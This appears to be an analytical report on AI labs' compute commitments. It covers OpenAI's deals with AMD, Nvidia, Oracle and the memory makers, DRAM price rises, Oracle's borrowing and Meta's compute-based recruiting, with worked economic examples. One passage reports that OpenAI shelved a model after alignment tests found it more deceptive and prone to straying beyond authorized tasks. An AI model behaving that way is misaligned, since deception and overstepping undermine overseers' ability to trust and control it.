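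The chip deals are less binding. OpenAI and AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, announced a deal for six gigawatts of chips. But AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to shareholders, says that OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. To encourage OpenAI to buy the other five, AMD gave it a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first batch of shares after AMD delivers the first gigawatt. It earns all of them only if it, or companies buying for it, purchase the full six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets ending at $600. At that price, the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions, and the warrant expires in October 2030.

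A reward for continuing can hold a buyer to a plan much as a penalty for stopping would. If one more gigawatt would earn OpenAI $10 billion in AMD shares, stopping costs it $10 billion. But the reward depends on AMD's share price, which would probably fall in the kind of slump that made OpenAI want to stop. The warrant would then give OpenAI much less reason to continue, whereas a take-or-pay contract binds a lab most tightly in a slump.

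Nvidia's ten-gigawatt deal with OpenAI had the weakest legal basis. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 Huang was saying Nvidia would decide on its investments in OpenAI one stage at a time, although he still expected Nvidia to join OpenAI's next funding round.

Broadcom's deal to supply chips designed for OpenAI began as a term sheet, an outline that the parties still had to turn into a contract. By September 2026 Broadcom planned to deploy 1.3 of the ten gigawatts in its 2027 financial year, but warned that the timing would depend on land, power and finished buildings.

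### What the changing totals count

Since late 2025, OpenAI's total has appeared to fall by more than half and then rise again. Most of the figures measure different things.

| Total | When it became public | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 trillion | October 2025 | Not stated | More than 20 gigawatts at about $50 billion each |
| About $1.4 trillion | November 2025 | Eight years | OpenAI's commitments, as Altman described them |
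| About $600 billion | February 2026 | To 2030 | OpenAI's target for compute spending |
| About $750 billion | July 2026, still in use in December | To 2030 | OpenAI's raised forecast for compute spending |
| About $856 billion | September 2026, from a July presentation | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |
| $614 billion | November 2026 | To 2030 | An analyst's estimate from disclosed contracts |

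The earliest total for OpenAI's commitments, about $1 trillion, came from multiplying capacity by cost rather than adding up contracts. The deals with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave covered more than 20 gigawatts, and OpenAI executives estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs around $50 billion. This method gives Nvidia's letter of intent the same weight as a signed contract. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

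The drop to $600 billion in February may be less of a retreat than it looks, because the new figure covered only the years to 2030 and the heaviest spending comes later. In *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, 杨 (2026) reports that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, expects OpenAI's disclosed contracts to cost $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. If spending stayed at that peak through 2033, the total would reach about $1.17 trillion. The shorter period could therefore explain up to $550 billion of the $800 billion drop. This calculation is rough, because OpenAI signed some of those contracts after Altman gave his figure. The rest of the drop may come from plans that were never binding, such as Nvidia's.

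The increase in OpenAI's cloud spending forecast to $750 billion in July reflected new agreements with cloud providers, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) says the purpose is to give OpenAI's models an edge while companies compete hard for compute.

The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation OpenAI prepared in the same month for a computing deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that February's figure covered "compute" while July's covered computing power and infrastructure, so the different definitions may explain part of the gap. The extra infrastructure could include data centres that OpenAI builds for itself. In July it announced one in Georgia, which may cost more than $30 billion, and contracted for 3.2 gigawatts of power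 to supply it between 2028 and 2032. The $750 billion figure still in use in December is therefore probably July's narrower forecast, not a cut from $856 billion.

Moerdler reached $614 billion by assuming that every contract he could identify runs on schedule, and he notes that delays and cancellations could reduce the total. OpenAI's own forecast of $750 billion is $136 billion higher. Unless OpenAI has undisclosed contracts, it could cut that $136 billion from its plan without breaching any agreement.

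The July presentation also shows how much OpenAI relies on other companies' money. OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate, it would increase 77% a year and total about $760 billion over the five years. OpenAI would spend more than that on computing and infrastructure alone. Even so, its projected cash shortfall for the period fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction.

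### What the promises were for

OpenAI's executives publicly said the company made the deals because it needed compute. "Everything starts with compute," Altman said in the NVIDIA announcement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted to "push back the frontier of intelligence". In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was more at risk from having too little computing power than too much, and that too little was also more likely. Events have so far supported him. In September 2026 OpenAI still considered itself badly short of compute, according to an unnamed New York Times source cited by 鲍 and 张. A company that expected such a shortage would have signed early even if nobody else had been watching.

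But a large public promise can also help a company get what it needs to keep it. A supplier needs a customer to sign a contract before it can borrow to build a data centre. Once the supplier starts building, OpenAI can show investors that it will have the capacity to serve many more customers, and the investors' money helps it pay the supplier. Each party goes ahead because it expects the others to. This can work even if OpenAI knows nothing the others don't, so it is closer to coordination than to a costly signal. The arrangement can also fail if enough of the parties lose confidence at once.

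Investors at first rewarded suppliers for their deals with OpenAI. Oracle's market value rose by $244 billion after its deal became known, and AMD's shares gained nearly 24% in a day. A higher share price makes it cheaper for a supplier to raise money by selling stock. By January 2026, investors had begun to treat OpenAI's promises as a risk to the supplier. Microsoft lost $360 billion of market value in a week, and Fortune reported that investors seemed to be reacting partly to the news that OpenAI made up so much of Microsoft's backlog.

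In April 2026, OpenAI also told its own investors that compute was its advantage over Anthropic, although by September Anthropic had signed for $517 billion of compute. Investors valued OpenAI at around $500 billion in September 2025 and $1.25 trillion in October 2026. Its valuation grew two and a half times while its revenue roughly quadrupled over about the same period, so it is hard to attribute the rise in valuation to the compute contracts.

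Critics doubted OpenAI's commitments from the start. "OpenAI is in no position to make any of these commitments," Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Financial Times in October 2025. An investor complained in the same article that the company had lacked cost discipline since its founding. Altman said that becoming profitable was "not in my top-10 concerns". OpenAI had raised only about $47 billion in venture capital, so Luria was right that it could not have paid $1 trillion from its own resources. But much of that total was optional, so OpenAI did not owe the full amount. A lab takes less risk when it can drop more of a commitment, but the commitment is then also weaker evidence of what the lab will do.

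Even a fully binding contract can be a weak signal of a lab's confidence in demand if the lab has little to lose. Suppose a lab with $20 billion signs for compute costing $100 billion. With strong demand, the compute brings in $150 billion and the lab gains $50 billion. With weak demand, it brings in only $30 billion. A lab that had to cover the whole bill would then lose $70 billion, so it would sign only if it thought the chance of strong demand was above 58%. But this lab would go bankrupt after losing its $20 billion, so signing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 29%. If demand is weak, the supplier gets $50 billion less than promised and has to look for another tenant. The supplier should therefore infer much less confidence from the signature than the size of the contract suggests.

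Suppliers can protect themselves by asking customers to pay in advance. Oracle collected $11.4 billion in customer prepayments in the three months to August 2026, about half of its operating cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Some of its newer customers also supply their own chips.

### Oracle's side of the bargain

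Oracle has borrowed heavily to meet demand for AI computing. In the financial year to May 2026 it spent $55.7 billion on data centres and other capital projects, while its operations brought in $32.0 billion. It issued $43 billion of bonds that year, some of them not due until 2066, decades after the chips will have worn out. Oracle borrows for the whole company, and only part of this debt is for OpenAI. When it announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during 2026, it also named Meta, Nvidia, TikTok and xAI among the customers it was building for, as Pulse 2.0's *Oracle Details $45 Billion-$50 Billion Equity And Debt Funding Plan* reports.

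Oracle rents many of its buildings. At the end of August 2026, it had signed leases worth $288 billion that had not yet begun. In its annual report, it warned that if key customers could not pay, it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space". Its leases usually run for different periods than its customers' contracts, so it may have to keep paying for a building after the customer's contract ends.

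If OpenAI stopped paying, its own shareholders would lose first. Oracle would then have to pay its landlords and bondholders from its other income while it looked for new tenants. Oracle's lenders have lent against its whole business, not just OpenAI's promise, and Oracle earned $17.1 billion in the year to May, so they would lose money only if the damage went well beyond one bad year.

This makes Oracle more firmly committed than OpenAI. Oracle owes interest on a bond as soon as it issues it, whereas OpenAI pays as data centres open. Once Oracle has built a site, OpenAI may also be able to negotiate a lower price. Suppose OpenAI has agreed to pay $15 million a year for each megawatt, and Oracle could get only $10 million from anyone else. If OpenAI threatened to leave and Oracle had no quick way to enforce the contract, Oracle would do better to accept $11 million than to lose its tenant.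 If other customers would pay $18 million, Oracle would have no reason to lower the price.

On its September 2026 earnings call, Oracle said it had renewed or resold every chip contract that expired in the previous quarter at a price 20% higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old, and that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips (龙, *甲骨文电话会*). While such prices last, OpenAI could probably leave its contract without costing Oracle much, and Oracle would have little reason to demand a large fee. But the expiring contracts were probably small compared with the six gigawatts that Oracle has agreed to provide to OpenAI, and several gigawatts coming onto the market together would push prices down. OpenAI would also be most likely to leave if demand for AI were weak, which would reduce what other tenants could pay.

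Moerdler thinks the large cloud companies face limited near-term risk from these contracts. He worries more about smaller specialists that depend on expensive borrowing and steady rental demand, because they could struggle once compute is no longer scarce. CoreWeave, one of the specialists, spent $5.7 billion more than it took in during the second quarter of 2026, according to 鲍 and 张.

On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need" for its OpenAI contract. It had just raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares, and was also counting on finance from its vendors. Oracle said any media reports to the contrary were wrong, but didn't name one. It posted the statement a minute after US markets closed, and its shares rose by as much as 3.3% in later trading, according to Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*.

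If Oracle is right, its own lack of money should no longer delay the capacity. In its statement, Oracle did not say whether OpenAI can pay for it. Oracle expects its cash flow to turn positive in the first half of 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in the following financial year. Both forecasts depend on large customers paying their bills.

Some of the capacity already exists. By September, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, then its newest flagship model. Most of the six gigawatts was still under development, so Oracle and OpenAI could delay or shrink some sites if demand fell short, although any leases Oracle had signed would limit the savings.

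### The autumn of 2026

In its next funding round, OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in October the company lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then cut the target to about $20 billion. By the end of the month it had raised less than half of the original $30 billion.

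Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, so the cut may reflect the wider market rather than a loss of confidence in OpenAI in particular. The company's enormous contracts did not protect it from that downturn. OpenAI's July forecast implies an average cash shortfall of about $56 billion a year until 2030. At that rate, $20 billion would last a little over four months, and the missing $10 billion would have covered about two more.

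Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and the same deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. OpenAI wanted to finish raising the money before Anthropic listed its shares, because the two companies seek money from many of the same investors.

At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Two flat months don't disprove a five-year forecast, but growth of 77% a year would have added about 10%, or $5 billion, to annualized revenue in that time. If revenue stays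 flat for much longer, OpenAI will have to raise more money, renegotiate its contracts or cut the part of its plan that it has not signed for.

OpenAI had a strong financial reason to release new models quickly because it had so much to pay for. In September, however, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

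OpenAI made this decision shortly before it had to persuade investors to fund it. That is good evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in argument, in which a lab with such large bills has to release whatever it has trained. OpenAI's compute bills would have been much the same either way, so it gave up the extra revenue that a better model might have earned. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, which limited that loss.

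The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI could slow its scaling. The company released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, only weeks after the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. Shelving GPT-6.1 did not require OpenAI to leave chips idle, because it could use them to train and test the next model or to answer customers' requests.

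## OpenAI's memory-chip agreements: reserving an input that rivals need

DuPont tried to keep its rivals small by building plants before they did. A buyer can try something similar by reserving a scarce input that its rivals need. In October 2025 OpenAI announced agreements with Samsung and SK hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, for a volume that might equal 40% of world output. Memory prices then rose roughly sevenfold in fifteen months, and some observers accused OpenAI of trying to deprive its competitors of memory chips.

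### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even if they all stay in business. A firm that cuts prices to drive out a rival loses money first and recovers it only if the rival leaves. Raising a rival's costs helps the firm sooner, because the rival charges more or sells less straight away.

Suppose memory makers can produce 100 units a year. One AI lab needs 20 units. Rival labs need another 20 and will pay almost anything for them. Makers of phones and computers buy 100 − 4P units when the price is P. At a price of 10 they buy 60, which together with the labs' 40 uses up the supply.

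Now the lab reserves 40 units before anyone else has ordered, and leaves 20 of them idle. The rival labs still take their 20, so only 40 remain for phones and computers. The price has to reach 15 before those buyers cut back that far. The rival labs pay 100 more in total for the same amount of memory.

If the lab bought at the old price, the idle units cost it 200. If the sellers had foreseen the shortage, they would have charged 15 for each of the 40 units, and the lab would have paid 600 instead of the 200 it needed to spend. The plan makes sense only if the lab gains more from its rivals' higher costs than it spends on the plan. This is an expensive way to hurt rivals, because phone and computer makers bear the whole cut in supply.

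### What OpenAI signed

AI processors need DRAM, the memory that holds the data a processor is working on. The most sought-after kind, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacked DRAM chips placed close to the processor. Manufacturers make DRAM on silicon discs called wafers and measure their output in wafers per month.

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that Samsung and SK hynix were "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month" to support Stargate, its data-centre programme. Both suppliers had signed letters of intent, but they described the figure more cautiously. SK Group (2025), to which SK hynix belongs, promised a production system able to meet demand from OpenAI of "up to" 900,000 wafers a month and left actual volumes to further talks. Samsung (2025) called the figure OpenAI's projected demand and said it would contribute toward meeting it. A year later, Jie (2026)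 confirmed in *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* that the 900,000 was a production target rather than a binding order.

The 40% share comes from press reports relayed in TrendForce News' *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*. If 900,000 wafers a month is 40% of world output, the total is about 2.25 million. But this compares future demand with current production. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, OpenAI and Korean officials expected demand to reach 900,000 wafers a month only toward 2029, when the industry should be producing more.

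The reported orders were much smaller. In March 2026, Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* cited a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung planned to supply OpenAI with up to 800 million gigabits of HBM4, the newest generation, in the second half of the year. Samsung expected to make at least 5.5 billion gigabits in 2026, so OpenAI would receive at most 15% of that output. TrendForce News reported that Nvidia and AMD would each receive more than OpenAI.

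The memory is for Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed. Each chip carries 216 gigabytes in six stacks, according to TrendForce News' *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026). The order of 800 million gigabits would therefore equip about 460,000 chips. With twelve layers to a stack, each layer holds 24 gigabits, and the order comes to about 33 million layers. If a wafer yields 200 good layers, Samsung would need about 28,000 wafers a month, or 3% of the 900,000. OpenAI also uses memory that Nvidia, AMD and cloud companies buy for the servers it rents, so its total consumption is larger.

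A binding contract may since have replaced Samsung's letter. According to 박 (2026), *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, Samsung was finishing long-term supply talks with five AI customers in August 2026, and industry observers thought OpenAI might be one of them. Altman returned to South Korea at the end of October to meet both suppliers, but nobody announced a memory deal (TechRadar, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*).

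### What happened to prices

The research firm TrendForce tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM. These prices rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. TrendForce first forecast a further rise of 55–60% for the next quarter, then raised its forecast to 90–95% in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The later figures in the table come from DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

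| Quarter | Rise in contract price over the previous quarter | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 45–50% | Reported afterwards |
| January–March 2026 | 90–95% | Forecast |
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% | Forecast |
| July–September 2026 | About 40% | Reported afterwards |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% | Forecast |

Together these increases would multiply the price by about seven. The multiple could be higher, since 东方财富网 reports increases of about 80% for the second quarter of 2026 and 20% for the fourth.

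Consumers were the first to notice the effects. *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal*, by a hardware commentator who goes by Tom, describes a computer memory kit whose price rose 156% in three weeks of November 2025 and a PC builder whose supplier quoted a delivery date thirteen months away. Micron, the third large memory maker, left the consumer market. Phone makers faced price increases of at least 70–75% for one common type of memory in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). They were still cutting production at the end of the year.

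Cloud companies got their memory but paid heavily for it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash storage chips would take 47% of the major providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total capital spending would grow by 50% in 2027, leaving about 9% less for everything else. OpenAI's rivals therefore have higher costs, but OpenAI rents most of its compute from the same cloud companies, which will try to pass those costs on to OpenAI.

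### How much of the rise OpenAI caused

There is no good estimate of how much the letters contributed to the rise in memory prices. TrendForce attributes the rise to demand from AI and data centres in general. StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* reports TrendForce's forecast for early 2026, in which American cloud providers lock in capacity and force other buyers to accept higher prices.

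Tom thinks the letters mattered more because they took everyone by surprise. His unnamed industry sources told him that neither Samsung nor SK hynix knew how large the other's deal was. Other buyers feared further secret deals and rushed to order. They had little memory in stock, because prices had been falling over the summer and changing tariffs had discouraged them from stocking up. In this account, even a letter that doesn't oblige anyone to buy can raise prices if other buyers believe it.

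This could explain part of the jump in late 2025, but it fits 2026 less well. An analyst cited in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* predicted that prices would ease if OpenAI scaled back and did not fulfil its contracts. Kotaku (2026) reported that Samsung's and Micron's shares fell by about a fifth in March 2026 amid claims that OpenAI would never turn the letters into orders. Yet contract prices kept rising, even though the only direct orders reported amounted to a few percent of the announced volume.

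A more direct test came at the end of 2026, when some cloud providers cut their memory orders. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports TrendForce's view that other cloud providers would quickly take up the DRAM these companies gave up, leaving the market tight. If so many buyers are waiting, losing any one of them makes little difference to the price. OpenAI's letters probably made the first few months of the shortage worse by hurrying other buyers, but the shortage would very likely have happened without the letters.

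### Foreclosure or insurance

Tom argues that OpenAI meant to deprive its competitors of memory chips. He claims that it was buying unfinished wafers it had no immediate use for and would leave in warehouses, at a time when Google and others were catching up with its models. Economists use the term "foreclosure" for a firm buying up an input to keep it from rivals.

The ordinary explanation for the agreements is that OpenAI feared a shortage. A company that buys Nvidia's processors gets the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with them, but one that designs its own chips has to arrange its own supply. The fear was reasonable. By late 2026 Samsung had sold all the HBM it would make in 2027, and SK hynix considered its output through 2029 accounted for, including volumes still under negotiation. SK hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply.

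Buying far more memory than OpenAI could use would be strong evidence of foreclosure, and the announced volume of 900,000 wafers a month does look excessive. Nvidia's GB300 processor carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, or 96 layers of 24 gigabits. If each processor needs 2 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment, a gigawatt runs 500,000 of them. Their HBM takes about 240,000 wafers if each wafer yields 200 good layers, so the announced volume would equip 45 gigawatts a year. Even if ordinary server memory took half the wafers, the rest would supply more than 22 gigawatts a year, while OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom cover 26 gigawatts over several years.

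But OpenAI named this volume and did not buy it. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, and a large forecast also encourages suppliers to add capacity. OpenAI said it wanted Samsung and SK hynix to produce more, and SK Group said 900,000 wafers was more than double the industry's HBM capacity. A firm trying to keep memory from its rivals would prefer supply to stay fixed, unless it could take all the new output itself.

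In the exclusive arrangement reported by the press, Samsung would be OpenAI's only supplier of HBM4 but could still sell more of it to Nvidia and AMD. Exclusivity terms would be further evidence of foreclosure if they instead stopped Samsung or SK hynix from selling to other labs.

The clearest sign would be idle stock, but OpenAI has acted as if it has none. In September 2026 it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan because it lacked capacity, and in October Altman called the market "very supply-constrained". Tom's claim about unfinished wafers also conflicts with SK Group's statement that its letter covered HBM, a finished product.

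Secrecy does little to settle the question, because the lab in the example would save 200 by signing for its 40 units before sellers noticed the coming shortage, whether or not it planned to use them.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI was protecting itself against a shortage more than trying to keep memory from rivals. The letters protected it poorly, though, because they left volumes open and so did not guarantee it any set amount. They probably helped mainly by giving the suppliers a reason to expand and OpenAI a place in the queue.

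### When reserving an input fails

The same example shows three ways in which a reservation can fail to hurt rivals.

| Situation | Units left for phones and computers | Price | Extra cost to rival labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab reserves 40 units and holds them | 40 | 15 | 100 |
| Suppliers add 20 units | 60 | 10 | None |
| Rival labs already hold contracts for 20 units at a price of 10 | 40 | 15 | None |
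| The lab takes only the 20 units it needs | 60 | 10 | None |

In earlier memory booms, manufacturers rushed to build factories, and a glut followed two or three years later. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise by no more than 5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That would slow the increase but leave rivals paying several times the 2025 price. Reserving memory could therefore give a lab an advantage for a couple of years, a long time in AI, but probably not much longer.

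Rivals have also signed contracts. Samsung plans to sell 60–70% of its memory capacity under long-term agreements, as 박 reports, and has already signed with its five largest data-centre customers, which industry observers believe are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. SK hynix has agreed terms with more than ten customers. Micron's agreements include take-or-pay clauses, and fourteen of the agreements guarantee the company about $100 billion. AMD signed a memorandum with Samsung in March 2026, and in July NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership with SK hynix, also based on letters of intent.

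These contracts secure rivals' supplies better than they protect rivals from price increases. Suppliers and customers typically renegotiate prices every six or twelve months, often within agreed limits. In the last quarter of 2026, such limits kept some sellers' price increases below the market average, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026).

Buyers without contracts are more exposed. If 65% of output is under contract and suppliers divert another 10% of output to AI customers, everyone else loses 29% of their supply. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. Since TrendForce expects total supply to grow in 2027, that estimate probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements. Those buyers include many makers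 of computers and memory modules, but few of OpenAI's main rivals.

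## Meta: compute as a promise to researchers

In 2025 Meta wanted its spending on compute to persuade researchers to join, much as OpenAI hoped its memory agreements would persuade suppliers to expand. Meta's Llama 4 models had fallen behind, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI data centres, called the largest of them an "epic fail". Zuckerberg set out to hire a new team from the labs that were ahead.

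### What a recruit can check

AI researchers test their ideas by training models. With too few chips, they run fewer experiments and can't find out whether an idea still works at a large scale. A researcher choosing between two labs therefore wants to know how much compute each would provide, but any lab can promise to be generous. A promised share of the chips is harder to enforce than a salary written into a contract, because it is harder to specify in advance and to check afterwards.

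A data centre under construction is better evidence because it is a costly signal. It also helps recruits judge whether they will have the means to do their work, whereas a high salary shows only how much the lab wants to hire them. Rivals can match a salary in days, but they may need years to build a large data centre.

The compute behind a researcher can cost more than a very large pay package. Suppose 100 researchers share half of a one-gigawatt data centre. Each has five megawatts, which would cost $250 million to build at Huang's estimate of $50 million a megawatt. But a recruit can't tell from seeing the building how the company will divide the chips between researchers and everyone else who wants them.

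### What Meta promised

Zuckerberg launched Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Meta invested $14 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the lab. The lab's goal was superintelligence, which Meta defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

In a post that July, Zuckerberg promised the lab's staff "the greatest compute per researcher", Converge Digest reported. A data centre called Prometheus would open in 2026 and draw more than a gigawatt, and another, Hyperion, would grow to five gigawatts over several years. He expected to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and added, according to Quartz, "We have the capital from our business to do this." To save time, Meta put some of its chips in tents. SemiAnalysis thought Meta was going from few chips per researcher to a great many.

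Zuckerberg repeated the promise to investors on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), where he said that people joining the lab would have "unparalleled compute". He also said he had become more convinced that frontier research needs the smallest group that can hold the whole project in their heads. A small team makes the promise easier to keep, because a company with few researchers can offer the most compute per person without having the most compute overall.

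Meta also pledged to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. Fortune (2025) reported that this figure covers all of Meta's US business operations, including new hires, so it is a poor measure of what researchers would get.

### The cost of being late

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he thought investing too little was the bigger risk. According to Fortune (2025), he reasoned that superintelligence might be possible in three years, and that a company that had planned for a later date would then have built too slowly.

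Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely superintelligence is to come early and how much of the money Meta could recover if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance it comes early, and building early wastes $200 billion if it comes late. Building early then pays on average only if being unprepared would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion. If Meta could recover half of the $200 billion by using the chips for something else, the threshold would fall to $900 billion. With the same recovery and a 25% chance of early superintelligence, it would fall to $300 billion.

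Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that if superintelligence took longer than he hoped, Meta would use the extra compute to improve its advertising and the feeds on its apps, which he said could profitably use much more than they had. Meta could also sell capacity to other companies, which he said were asking for it almost every week. In the worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early. It would then accept some loss as the equipment aged and stop adding capacity until it needed more.

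The argument supports building sooner, but it doesn't show how much to build. Being late might cost trillions, yet the next $10 billion is worth spending only if it makes Meta less likely to be late. That depends partly on whether Meta lacks chips or good ideas for using them.

Meta's shares plunged after the October call, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Zuckerberg was addressing both investors and recruits, since either could read the transcript. Investors wanted to hear that Meta could slow down if its bet on compute went badly, while recruits wanted to hear that it wouldn't.

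### Who joined, who left, and why

Zuckerberg named 11 key hires in the memo that introduced the lab, and by October 2025 he was claiming it had the "highest talent density in the industry". There is no standard measure of talent density, but Meta had hired prominent people from its rivals, including Jiahui Yu from OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist.

Pay was part of the reason. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that only a few leadership jobs came with packages of that size, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). Zuckerberg's explanation was that Meta had everything needed to build leading models and deliver them to billions of people. But he gave it while asking investors to accept higher spending on compute, so he had a reason to emphasize compute over pay.

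Because Meta offered money and chips together, we can't tell from the hires alone which mattered more. The researchers who joined in mid-2025 were paid at once, but they had only a promise of compute because Prometheus wasn't due to open until later. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for Meta in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI earlier that year after working at the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI also had an enormous amount of compute, so Meta's total probably wasn't what decided his move. He may have been drawn by a larger share of compute per researcher, or by pay.

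Yu left Meta in August 2026, after 14 months, to found a company. He said that something vital to humanity's future was getting little attention and that he wanted to work on it full time. A new company would almost certainly give him less compute than Meta did, at least at first, so Meta's compute and pay were not enough to keep him. Ruoming Pang, another well-known researcher, had also left. Andrew Tulloch followed in September, after delaying his departure until Meta had launched its new Muse assistant and models, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026) noted that his reasons are unclear.

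Compute may work as an entry requirement, which would fit these cases. Few ambitious researchers would join a lab that lacked the compute for their work, but several labs have enough, and among those a researcher may choose on pay, colleagues or the project. If so, Meta's data centres made the company a serious option for people who would otherwise have ignored it, but did much less to keep them once they had joined.

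### What the new lab produced

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It ranked fourth on the index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, whose *Muse Spark* (2026) described Meta as back in the AI race. The firm's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) reports that an improved version scored 51 in July, nine points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The original scored 43 in that comparison, so the lab gained eight points in three months.

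Meta says Muse Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier mid-sized model, with less than a tenth of the compute, according to VentureBeat. Meta therefore got back into contention mainly through better methods rather than a bigger training run. This is some evidence that it had lacked ideas more than chips, which weakens the case that underspending was its greatest risk.

The compute was not necessarily wasted, though. Researchers use many chips on experiments before they settle on a method, and a large allowance for each person may be why a small team found this one so quickly. According to Fortune (2026), Meta was also using Muse Spark to test its approach before training larger models in the same family. Between July and September 2026, according to Meta (2026), the company launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model", evidently not counting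 Muse Spark as one.

### How firm the promise is

Meta owns much of its capacity, so it can't leave on 90 days' notice as some tenants can. Its advertising business also makes it less likely than OpenAI to run out of money halfway through a build-out. A recruit can therefore be fairly confident that Meta will finish its data centres. But spending has grown much faster than revenue, and Meta has started to rely on borrowing.

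| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $47.5 billion | $60.8 billion |
| Capital spending | $17.0 billion | $31.1 billion |
| Free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) | $8.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Cash and securities at the end of the quarter | $47.1 billion | $90.3 billion |
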